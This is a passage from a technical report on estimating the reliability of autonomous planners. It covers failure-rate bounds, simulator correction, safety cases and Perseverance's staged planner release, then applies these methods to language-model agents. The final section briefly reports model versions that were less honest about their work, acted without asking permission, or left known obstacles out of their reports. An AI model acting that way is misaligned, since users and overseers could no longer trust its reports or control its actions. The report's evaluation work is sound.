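| Morning | Share of real days | Failures in 100 tests | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Cold | 9% | 5 | 0.45% |
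| Dust storm | 1% | 30 | 0.30% |

The planner failed 35 of the 300 tests, or 12 percent, but its estimated failure rate in real use is only 0.75 percent. That estimate is uncertain, mainly because passing all 100 tests on ordinary mornings is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent on such mornings, which would add 2.7 percentage points to the total. The team would therefore learn most about reliability from more tests on ordinary mornings, though it would probably find more bugs by testing in dust storms.

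*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) recommends making the number of tests of each kind proportional to how often that kind occurs in real use. It also provides a way to recalculate the bound when real use differs from the tests.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

In an open environment, some real situations may have no counterpart in the tests at all. Let q be their share of real use, and p the limit on the failure rate everywhere else. The tests give no information about the unsampled share, so in the worst case the planner fails every time there. The overall failure rate can then reach

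(1 − q)p + q.

With p at 1 percent and q at 2 percent, this is 0.98 × 1 + 2, or 2.98 percent. Two-thirds of the possible failures come from conditions that nobody tested. Running 30,000 tests instead of 300 would cut p to 0.01 percent, but the total would still be just over 2 percent.

The rule for failure-free trials also gives an upper limit on q. If a team examines 150 real days picked at random and finds that its tests covered the conditions on all of them, it can be 95 percent confident that q is below 2 percent. Since either limit could be wrong, the team can be only 90 percent confident that both hold.

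This requires records from the real environment. Perseverance's team could test its planner on about a year of the rover's own operations, but the first vehicle to land on an unfamiliar moon will have no such record. The team must also be able to recognise an unfamiliar day. If nobody has thought of soft sand as a separate condition, the team won't recognise a day on soft sand as unfamiliar until the wheels slip.

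*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a way to compare the mix of conditions in a self-driving car's test set, such as weather and road type, with the mix expected in use. It gives the match as a range instead of a single number because developers can only infer the true mix from limited data. The comparison can show that there are too few tests in rain, but it can't detect a condition missing from the list of categories.

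When engineers can't estimate q, they can try to reduce it by allowing the planner to run only within its declared range of conditions. The agent then stops in some untested situations instead of acting in them, and loses working time as a result.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Simulated trials are cheap enough to run by the thousand, but they measure how often the planner fails in the simulator. A small number of paired trials, in which the simulator and the real machine face the same situation, can correct for the difference. The corrected estimate is

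average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 random drives by the small rover, and 600 reach their target. They then pick another 100 random drives and run each one in the simulator and outdoors. Of these, 58 succeed in the simulator and 54 outdoors. Six drives succeed only in the simulator and two only outdoors, so the average difference is (2 − 6)/100, or −4 points. The corrected success rate is 60 − 4 = 56 percent.

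The uncertainty has two sources. The variance of the 100 differences is 0.079, and the variance of the 1,000 simulated results is 0.24. The standard error is therefore

√(0.079/100 + 0.24/1,000) = 0.032,

which gives a 95 percent interval of about 50 to 62 percent. The 100 outdoor drives alone would give 44 to 64 percent, and the engineers would need about 240 of them to match the narrower interval. The simulator alone would give 57 to 63 percent, which is narrower still but does not allow for the simulator's bias.

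Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this method on a robot arm. They trained a controller on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. On 60 objects tested in both reality and simulation, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. On 700 further simulated objects, it was 0.174. The corrected estimate is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188), or about 0.23.

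With the simulator, the team's 90 percent interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 using only the real trials. Without it, an interval that narrow would have required more real trials, so the method saved about a quarter of the total otherwise needed. More simulations could not shrink the interval much further, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely the team knew the simulator's bias.

In another test, the method did not help. A more general controller scored 0.98 on average in reality, and its simulated and real scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The differences between paired scores varied more than the real scores, so the correction added uncertainty. A team can check for this on its first few pairs before running thousands of simulations.

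The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects are a random sample from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching computer models, so they took the extra objects from a separate library and removed those without a real counterpart. The stated confidence is therefore approximate.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports similar savings for self-driving cars and four-legged robots, using a related technique. *X4Val* (2026) extends this technique to teams that have no matching pairs, for instance because their real data came from an earlier version of the controller. It trains a neural network to relate the unmatched data.

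Paired trials are of little use for rare failures. If the planner fails once in 10,000 drives, 100 pairs will almost certainly contain no real failure, and the correction will be close to zero whether or not the simulator is right. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of a related problem. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent), and a simulator passes a test that requires its rate to be within two percentage points of the road result. The developers then run 50,000 simulations and get an interval of 2.7 to 3.0 percent. This interval is for the simulator's failure rate, not the car's, and it excludes the road estimate.

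### Remaining defects as a second check

The earlier estimate of 6 to 78 defects in Perseverance's planner can be used to check any claim that the planner is nearly free of faults, but only roughly, because the estimate relies on defect rates that Chien cites from sources dated 1987 to 1991. A survey of military systems from the same period found 5 to 55 defects per thousand lines of code, which would mean at least 280 defects in this planner.

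Most of these defects need not be dangerous, because a few defects usually cause most failures. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug. The failure rate fell to 11 percent after they removed a second bug and to 0.26 percent after a third. Removing three more only lowered it to 0.08 percent. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

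Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turn a number of faults into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per plan, and programmers remove it as soon as it causes one. It survives t plans with a probability of about e^(−λt), so after t plans it adds an expected λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. This is small for common faults, which programmers have probably removed by then, and for rare ones, which seldom cause failures. It peaks at λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). The expected failure rate from N initial faults is therefore at most

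N/(et).

If a planner starts with 78 faults and runs on 10,000 situations typical of real use, its expected failure rate afterward is at most 0.29 percent per plan. If it starts with six faults, the limit is 0.02 percent. The calculation assumes that every repair works and introduces no new fault.

The harm from a fault also depends on where it is. A bug in the code that ranks options may make the small rover miss a photograph, while one in the code that checks the battery could end the mission. Counting faults per line also misses code that correctly implements a mistaken idea. Chien notes that most anomalies on Earth Observing One were systems engineering problems rather than core software errors.

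### Repeated runs, stopping rules and changes

Some planners make random choices during their search, so the same situation can lead to different results with different random seeds. If a team runs 100 situations with three seeds each and sees no failures, it has 300 results but not necessarily 300 independent trials. If the situation alone determines whether the planner fails, the extra runs add no information, and the limit on the failure rate is 3/100, or 3 percent. The limit is 3/300, or 1 percent, only if the seed alone determines whether it fails.

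Repeated runs of the same situation are still useful for measuring how much a planner's failures depend on the random seed. Suppose the small rover's planner runs out of time on 20 percent of single runs. If it fails on a fifth of seeds in every situation, the rover can try again with a new seed, and three attempts will all fail only 0.8 percent of the time. If it fails on every seed in a fifth of situations, trying again won't help.

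Failures that come in groups are another sign that trials are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures increase the further testing needed to restore confidence. The log should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied safety software that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. They show that records that don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

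Before testing begins, the team has to decide when it will stop. A planner that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row on a single attempt. But if the testers dismiss each failure as a fluke and start counting again, they are certain to get 300 in a row eventually, after about 1,900 more tests on average, even though the planner has not improved. A fair rule can allow for one failure in advance, but the team then needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

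Full coverage is not enough to justify stopping the tests either, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, coverage cannot be converted into a failure rate.

A planner repaired after a failure is a new program, and the earlier passes are evidence about the old one. The Remote Agent's developers released new software for testing every six to eight weeks, and the testers ran the full set of cases on each release. Rerunning old cases can show that a repair broke something, but testers need new random cases to measure the new version's reliability, because the programmers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

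A new environment also makes old evidence less relevant. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and is about to drive in spring and summer. They criticise the usual practice of counting either all of the old evidence or none of it. Their method gives it partial weight, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new conditions are no more dangerous. In an example with 90 percent confidence, they report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the software for future work.

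### Safety cases

When a team can't run enough trials to support the claim it needs to make, it can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with a proof, a test or an expert's reasoning.

For the small rover, the main claim might be that its plans will drain the battery at most once in 10,000 days. The team first uses 300 random trials to show that the planner proposes a battery-draining plan on at most 1 percent of days. The team then gives the charge monitor 300 such plans, and the monitor stops them all, so it misses at most 1 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 10,000, with 600 trials instead of 30,000.

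Writing out the argument shows that the multiplication is valid only if the 300 bad plans resemble the ones the planner really produces. If engineers invented plans with obvious faults, or if a faulty battery reading can mislead both the planner and the monitor, the true rate could be close to 1 percent. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires explicit treatment of such "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. They also describe UL 4600, a safety standard that gives assessors a structure for scrutinising the evidence.

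A safety case can also include what engineers believed before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for a partial belief and then assumes the worst case that fits it. Suppose they are 80 percent confident, from proofs and reviews, that the planner fails at most once in 10,000 plans, and they want 95 percent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst case puts the 80 percent at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20 percent just above one in 1,000. After n trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are

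(0.8/0.2) × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ.

For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 1,730 trials with this method, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make the necessary testing feasible for self-driving cars if initial confidence is high enough.

The objection is that such an argument rests on judgment. Engineers who start out 90 percent confident need only 830 trials, while those who start at 50 percent need 3,270, and no test can establish which starting confidence is right. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Arguments for very high reliability often assume that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that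 experiments cannot confirm this at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

The purely statistical approach also requires judgment, since somebody has to decide which situations are typical and how many are missing. The Remote Agent's flight managers had no measured failure rate and approved the planner because the tests gave them enough confidence. A safety case would have recorded their reasons in a form that others could challenge. But a safety case can also make a weak argument look rigorous, particularly when the team that wants to launch writes it.

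A team can rely less on judgment by making a claim about a shorter period. If the chance of failure is at most 1 percent per day, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 97 percent over a year, but only 10 percent over the next ten days. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops this idea for autonomous vehicles. Operators use the vehicle for a limited period, and safe operation during that period supports a claim about a longer one.

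## Releasing a planner in stages: the Perseverance rover

Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, but its onboard planner did not take over the rover's daily schedule until 5 October 2023. Engineers had started work on it in 2016 and hoped to use it within 90 days of landing, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). The project paused from April 2020 to May 2022. The delay gave the team a long record of the same rover working in the same place, which few people testing a planner have.

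### A timetable with too much margin

Before they had the planner, operators wrote each plan as a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. An activity that ran too long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. Operators allowed enough time to keep this to fewer than one plan in 100, which led to the early finishes and idle waiting described earlier.

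Waiting drains Perseverance's battery because the rover's nuclear generator supplies a small, steady amount of power, less than the rover uses just by being awake. The battery therefore charges only while the rover sleeps, and if it runs low, the rover may have to spend a whole day recharging.

With the planner, operators instead send a list of activities with priorities, allowed start times and conditions. The greedy scheduler described earlier places the activities one by one. A second program, the plan controller, acts as the executive and checks the schedule about once a second. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle and the activity is ready, or delay an activity if something is not ready.

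Suppose the small rover's schedule has the photograph at 10:00, the soil measurement at 11:00 and the drive at noon. If the photograph ends at 10:45, the controller starts the soil measurement immediately. If the photograph runs until 11:10, the controller delays the soil measurement, which then ends at 12:10. That is too late for the drive to finish by 14:00, so the controller vetoes the drive and the scheduler revises the plan.

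The old timetable's margins would have protected the small rover's drive. Chien's lessons from operations include setting a cutoff for earlier activities when a later one has a strict deadline. Here, an 11:00 cutoff for the photograph would save the drive.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains that the engineers also restricted what the planner could do. The planner cannot move the rover's communication windows. It starts the same kind of command sequences that operators had always used, and its requests to sleep or wake go through the same program as requests from Earth. The fault monitors that guard against human error still run beneath it.

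### Heuristics chosen with testing in mind

Moffi and colleagues describe a deliberately suboptimal planner. The team targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted that the rover would leave some time and energy unused.

*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) compares three ways of scheduling energy. Energy is difficult to schedule because an activity may keep the rover awake for longer, and the extra energy this uses depends on when the activity starts.

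Suppose the small rover is due to sleep at 11:00, and operators add a 20-minute photograph that can start at any time from 11:00 to 11:40. Staying awake uses 1 unit of energy every 10 minutes, and the rover has 4 units to spare after allowing for the photograph itself. If the photograph starts at 11:00, the rover stays awake for an extra 20 minutes and needs 2 units. If it starts at 11:40, the rover stays awake for an extra hour and needs 6.

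| Method | What it does | Result for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Max Duration | Assumes the longest extension for every start time | Rejects it, because 6 units is too much |
| Probe | Checks only the start nearest to the operators' preferred time | Accepts it if they prefer 11:10 (3 units), rejects it if they prefer 11:30 (5 units) |
| Linear | Calculates every start time that the energy allows | Accepts any start up to 11:20 |

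All three methods obey the energy limit, but only Linear always finds a valid time if one exists. (Probe can extend a waking period here, unlike the version in the 2019 analysis discussed earlier, but it still tests only one start time.)

Chi and colleagues ran the methods on six plans of 20 to 40 activities each. They varied the starting charge from 40 percent, the minimum allowed, to 80 percent, above which activities rarely failed to fit. Max Duration placed the fewest activities. It was also the slowest, because it often failed to find a place for an activity and kept searching. As in the 2019 analysis, Probe produced about as many full schedules as the complete method, and it took about half as long.

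The tie occurs partly because the scheduler never backtracks. When Linear finds room for a long activity that Probe would miss, that activity uses energy that several shorter ones might have needed later. Linear also assumes that energy use rises at a constant rate, which is not always accurate.

The experiments showed that Probe lost little, so its simplicity favoured it, since simpler code is also easier to validate. The evidence is limited because Chi and colleagues measured running times on a workstation instead of the rover's computer. The experiments also relied on preferred start times, a feature that operators have never switched on, so the planner in use may probe different times from those in the experiments.

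The team made a similar choice when it rejected an adjustable commit window. The commit window is the period just before an activity starts, when the scheduler can no longer change that activity.

Chien gives no figure for the gain from an adjustable window, but it would probably have been small. The plan controller can already start the next activity early when the scheduler finishes early. In the first year on Mars, scheduling took 6 seconds on average. Even if every run wasted a full minute, the rover would lose 16 minutes a day at its average of 16 runs.

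Other features were installed on the rover but stayed switched off, including optimising the amount of stored data, pausing activities for communication windows and the more complicated kinds of dependency. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) explains that these features were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them.

### The test campaign

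Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign for the first release covered its 154 requirements in 32 verification activities, each a group of related test cases. After the coverage reviews described earlier, the testers refined the cases in a quick simulation, ran the official tests and searched the output for anything they could not explain. A second review had to approve the results before they counted as evidence.

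The team used four testbeds:

| Testbed | Real parts | Simulated parts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Everything else | Drafting test cases |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Computer, battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments | Most official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments | Speed and some heating tests |
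| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | None of the systems listed above | Rehearsing whole days of work |

The Workstation Testset ran six to eight times faster than real time, so one Martian day took three or four hours. Many cases lasted several days, and the team automated them so a whole verification activity could run unattended.

Teams working on earlier satellites had tested mainly by varying complete scenarios. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) argues that this was not enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complicated than those satellites and conditions on Mars vary more than in orbit. The rover's team mostly tested one capability at a time, such as waking up or handling a low battery, and used complete scenarios as a second check.

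The testers based many of those scenarios on plans that the rover had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days, adapting them so that the planner was in control. Recorded durations, temperatures and battery levels made the simulations more realistic, but when the planner moved an activity to a different time, the simulator had to calculate the result.

The team had also intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, but dropped them once it had real plans. Reich and Chien write that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been ready at landing. The real plans represented ordinary days well, but they covered only about three-quarters of a Martian year and included only combinations that had actually occurred, whereas random variation might have produced rarer ones.

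Testing for the first release uncovered 57 anomalies. The team fixed some in the software and handled others with workarounds, such as new rules for operators. After each fix, the tester reran the case that had failed. The team also repeated a large share of its tests on the next version of the flight software. A workaround needs less new testing than a fix, but a rule protects the rover only if operators remember it.

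Reich and Chien later counted 182 test cases in 35 verification activities, 139 requirements passed and 59 problem reports. Their count has fewer requirements than the earlier one but more of everything else. They do not explain the difference, so the two sets of totals may not count the same things.

To diagnose failures in flight, the engineers built a tool that reruns the scheduling code on Earth from the rover's actual starting conditions. The rover may revise its schedule up to 55 times a day and can send back only a summary of each result. The rerun shows every step of the search, so engineers can see why the scheduler left out an activity.

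### A test of dependencies

One test checked what happens when an activity that others depend on fails. The plan contained activities A to E. C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run once C had either finished or dropped out of the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way.

The scheduler first placed all five activities. During the run, the test engineer sent a command that made A fail. The scheduler then dropped C but kept D and E, which could still run. The testers also checked the case in which A succeeds and C goes ahead.

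Perseverance's driving team planned to use this structure. On the small rover, A might be a check of the wheels, B the last use of the arm, C the drive, D a photograph of the surroundings and E a soil measurement. If the wheel check fails, the rover should not drive, but it can still do the other activities. If D had required the drive to finish, the rover would have lost three activities because of one failure. The dependency also stops the scheduler from moving D ahead of a drive that is still in the plan.

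Another test covered a reference to an activity that did not exist. B could run if A had succeeded or if X had not been scheduled, and there was no X in the plan. The team's requirement treats any condition about an unknown activity as false, so the second condition failed even though X had not been scheduled. If an operator mistypes a name, the rover may skip an activity, but it won't run one whose safeguard is missing.

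### Heating problems

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner. The planner has to handle the changing heating times described earlier, neighbouring activities that share a heater, and heating that continues while the rover sleeps. Several critical anomalies in the test campaign involved heating. To test heating, engineers replaced the simulated temperature readings with values that followed a Martian day or a device warming up. They also edited the tables of heating times to make the planner produce particular schedules.

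An activity that must start within a narrow window is especially vulnerable to errors in predicted heating time. Suppose the small rover must start a photograph between 08:00 and 08:10. The scheduler expects the camera to need 20 minutes of heating, so the heater comes on at 07:40. The morning is colder than predicted, and the camera needs 35 minutes. The rover loses the photograph because the controller can delay it only until 08:10, and the camera is not ready until 08:15.

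If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, Perseverance's planning software on Earth now inserts a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. On the small rover, the helper would start at 07:40 and the heater at 07:20, so the camera would be ready at 07:55 even if it needed 35 minutes. This restores some of the margin that the planner was supposed to remove, so the rover has to wake up earlier, heat the camera in colder air and keep it warm for longer.

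Some hardware allows even less flexibility. Switching the rock-sample arm's heater puts extra load on the arm, which could disturb its force measurements, trigger fault protection or cause damage. Operators therefore have to keep the rover awake across several activities, although the planner would normally let it sleep between them to save energy.

### From rehearsals to routine use

The planner gained control in steps over more than a year:

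| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | First rehearsal with the test rover on Earth, mainly using cameras and other remote instruments |
| November 2022 | Second rehearsal, including the test rover's first drive under the planner |
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars |
| July 2023 | Training for more than 150 staff, in seven sessions |
| 2–14 August 2023 | Full rehearsal with normal staffing and deadlines |
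| 25 August 2023 | Operators start writing plans as flexible activities and constraints |
| 5 October 2023 | First routine use on Mars |

In the first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. The trial showed that the planner could start activities early or late, stop one that ran too long and hand back control. The second trial added communication windows, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran real engineering and science work for a whole Martian day.

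Waldram explains that the trials checked whether evidence from the simulators applied to the real rover. They did not test the operators' daily routine, because engineers had prepared the plans well in advance.

The August rehearsal filled that gap. Teams planned a day's work, ran it on the test rover and used the results to plan the next day, as they would on Mars. They met every listed objective except heating that continues from one plan into the next, which they marked as partly met. In separate exercises, operators practised switching between the planner and the old method. For about six months after the release, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the daily planning team.

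In the first release, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order was fixed. This made the planner's behaviour easier for operators to follow but limited the savings. Once operators trusted the planner, removing these restrictions became the team's main priority, second only to urgent repairs. The second release let the planner reorder activities, start drives earlier and add optional observations when the rover had time and energy to spare. The team could test these features while the first release was already working on Mars.

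### Results on Mars

By 25 September 2025, the planner had executed 384 plans, carrying out 11,864 activities requested by the rover's users. No anomaly had forced a return to the old method, though operators did go back to it for planned reasons, including a software update and the period from 8 November to 1 December 2023 when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. In the abstract for an October 2026 talk, Chien reports more than 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025.

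If the 384 plans were independent and typical of future ones, the 3/n rule would put the chance of a forced return below 0.8 percent per plan. The plans don't meet those conditions well, because the team added features along the way. A forced return is also a lenient measure of failure, because operators had good reason to put up with smaller problems. Waldram notes that keeping the old method in regular use would have meant maintaining two sets of procedures, with more confusion and a greater risk of commanding errors.

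From October 2023 to March 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports concerned the planner or the new tools and procedures around it. Six of these involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of the six to faulty heating data, one and a half to the planner's flight software and one to a process on the ground, using halves where a report had more than one cause. Most of the failures therefore came from information that people and tools on Earth gave the planner, much like the modelling errors on Earth Observing One.

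The planner also wasted some of the energy it was meant to save. It kept the rover's computer on to stop the battery from charging past a set limit. Doing so used more energy than letting the rover's resistors burn off the excess. The schedule satisfied its constraints, but operators wanted the energy for science. They could reduce the waste by adding optional activities, letting the battery run lower and correcting the cautious power estimates used on Earth.

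The planner still brought substantial benefits. After failed attempts to collect a rock sample on the rover's 942nd and 947th Martian days, the planner switched the rover off early. Moffi and colleagues say this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, and let the team try again the next day instead of recharging. Gaines estimates that the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully.

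The extra distance is harder to verify than the number of plans because it depends on an estimate of how far the rover would have driven with the old method, and nobody ran a second rover that way for comparison.

### Conditions that other teams may not have

Perseverance could explore Mars without its planner, so the team could wait until it had enough data and spend two more years testing and training. Waiting isn't possible on a mission that needs its planner from the first day. CADRE's two weeks on the Moon and the Remote Agent's two-day experiment are too short to collect hundreds of days of records before handing over control.

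The rover also had an unusually good fallback. Operators had used the old method every day since landing, and its command sequences and fault monitors remained in place. If the planner had failed, the rover could have continued its mission, though less efficiently. Engineers who build a fallback only for emergencies have to validate it separately and may have little experience using it.

All the evidence about this campaign comes from people at JPL, which built, tested and operates the planner. Counts of plans and distances need little interpretation, but the team had to use its judgement to identify the causes of failures and estimate the size of the savings. Outside reviewers would need the incident reports and the schedules from before and after October 2023 to check those judgements.

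## Applying these methods to language-model agents

Perseverance's engineers tested a planner that changed only when they changed it, in a place where nobody could interfere with it. A furniture shop that uses a language-model agent to manage its deliveries has neither advantage. Customers write to the agent in their own words, carriers change their prices, and the model's supplier may replace it within months. Some of the spacecraft teams' methods still work in the shop, but others need something the agent lacks.

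### What carries over

| Method | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements and automatic checks | Fully for a written plan, partly for direct action | A program can reject a bad plan before anything happens, but a check of the final result can miss harm along the way |
| Metamorphic tests | Fully | They compare runs without looking inside the agent, though random outputs mean more runs |
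| Proofs about the heuristic | Not at all for the model | Nobody can write the model's heuristic down as a formula |
| Choosing tests by parameter values | Partly | Testers can list prices and dates, but not everything a customer might write |
| Simulators | Partly | Simulated people may behave unlike real ones, and the model may notice the simulation |
| Limits on the failure rate | Partly | Each new model restarts the count |
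| Separate checks during operation | Partly | A check can block a bad action but can't make the agent find a good one |
| Staged release | Fully | It works for any system whose powers people can widen gradually |

A proof like LeanPlan's works only for a heuristic that someone can state exactly, so it can't cover the shop agent's learned habits. Engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary software around the agent, for example that a payment program never exceeds its daily limit.

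The range of inputs is also much harder to describe. The Remote Agent's testers could list values for twenty parameters, but a customer may write a request in their own words, such as "Tuesday, unless my sister has the car". Testers can sort messages into types, such as ordinary, contradictory and angry, and combine every type with every price level. But two messages of the same type can still lead to different bookings, so testing one gives little evidence about how the agent will handle the other.

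Random outputs make each test less informative. Suppose the agent, given a particular order, books the wrong date in one run out of 50. A single test of that order will pass 98 percent of the time, and ten repeats will all pass 82 percent of the time. Metamorphic tests have to compare success rates. If the agent handles an order correctly in 90 percent of runs with one wording and 80 percent with another, testers need about 200 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

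New models are released faster than a shop can test them. Under the 3/n rule, a shop with 40 orders a day needs just over two years without a serious mistake to show that its agent makes such mistakes on fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders.

A newer model may also behave worse. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more often pushed ahead without asking the user for permission. An update can change one behavior while most scores stay the same. OpenAI's safety documentation, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. A shop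 that relied on the agent's daily reports would notice that change only through its customers.

People make the environment even harder to reproduce because, unlike the sand a rover crosses, they adapt to the agent. A customer who discovers that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a scratch may mention one again and tell friends. The failure rate can then rise after the tests end, even though nobody has changed the agent. Testers often have another language model play the customer, which makes conversations cheap to run, but they have to check the simulated customers against real ones.

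### A route that people checked before the rover moved

These difficulties matter less when the model only writes a plan. For Perseverance's two demonstration drives in December 2025, engineers at JPL used Claude, Anthropic's language model, only to plan the route, a job that human drivers normally do.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers began by giving Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then studied images taken from orbit. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) adds that Claude had ground-slope data and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.

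Claude laid out waypoints for a Mars rover, the fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers developed for earlier Mars rovers.

The engineers ran these commands through a simulation that the rover's team uses every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards on the way, and to confirm that the commands would work with the flight software. Human drivers also reviewed the route, using images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen. The images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December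 and 246 metres on 10 December.

The correction at the sand ripples is the most useful part of this example for designing checks. A simulator that built its terrain only from the orbital images would have missed the same detail Claude did, however many variables it modelled. The drivers could improve the route because they had another source of information, although JPL's account states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark about the ground images. The figure of 500,000 variables indicates how detailed the simulation was, but not how many situations it covered.

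If a waypoint had still been badly placed, ENav could have steered the rover around obstacles near it.

Two successful drives provide very little evidence about how often Claude's routes would fail. At 95 percent confidence, two successes in two attempts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. A record of the changes reviewers make to each route would be more informative, because it would include mistakes that were corrected before the routes were sent to Mars. The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will halve the time they spend on routes, but two drives are also too few to test that estimate.

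### Checking plans against physics

Reviewing hundreds of plans by hand is impractical, but a program can do much of the checking when physics determines whether a plan is possible. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested five agents on 35 space-mission problems of seven types, such as scheduling observations, photographing a region and designing a group of relay satellites.

Each agent received documents, data files and scientific software, and had two hours on an eight-core computer. It had to write its own planning program and submit the resulting plan. It could run a checker as it worked. Afterwards, an external checker reconstructed the plan and recalculated what each satellite could see, whether every action fell within its permitted time, and whether the satellites had enough resources. An invalid plan scored zero, and a valid one earned a score for how much of the mission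 it accomplished. These are the results for three of the seven types:

| Agent | Valid plans out of 35 | Communications schedule | Regional coverage | Stereo images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 35 | 69 | 72 | 69 |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 66 | 73 | 0.25 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 60 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 60 | 21 | 19 |
| OpenCode with MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 38 | 18 | 0 |
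| Best specialised solver | – | 62 | 86 | 96 |

The second row shows why validity isn't enough. Every plan from Kimi K2.6 was valid, but its stereo photographs often failed to form usable pairs, so the mission got almost nothing. Of all 175 runs, 12.6 percent ended with an invalid plan, and another 9.1 percent ended with a valid plan that scored zero, like the empty timetable for the small rover.

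On four of the seven types, the top agent's average was higher than the best specialised solver's, although the solvers' plans were not necessarily the best possible. In one successful run, the agent had to design satellites that would revisit targets often enough. It wrote its own model of the orbits, but the checker rejected its plan because a satellite would point 30.041 degrees away from straight down, and the limit was 30. The agent then corrected its model until the model agreed with the checker.

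Running the checker didn't guarantee a good plan. On regional coverage, Claude Opus 4.6 never ran it and scored 21, while GPT-5.4 ran it about eight times per problem and scored 72. But MiniMax M2.7 ran it about 26 times per problem and scored only 18. Wang and colleagues found that this model often stopped once it had a feasible plan.

Stopping at the first acceptable answer is a planning heuristic. A test can expose it if the first answer that passes the check is poor and finding a better one takes more searching.

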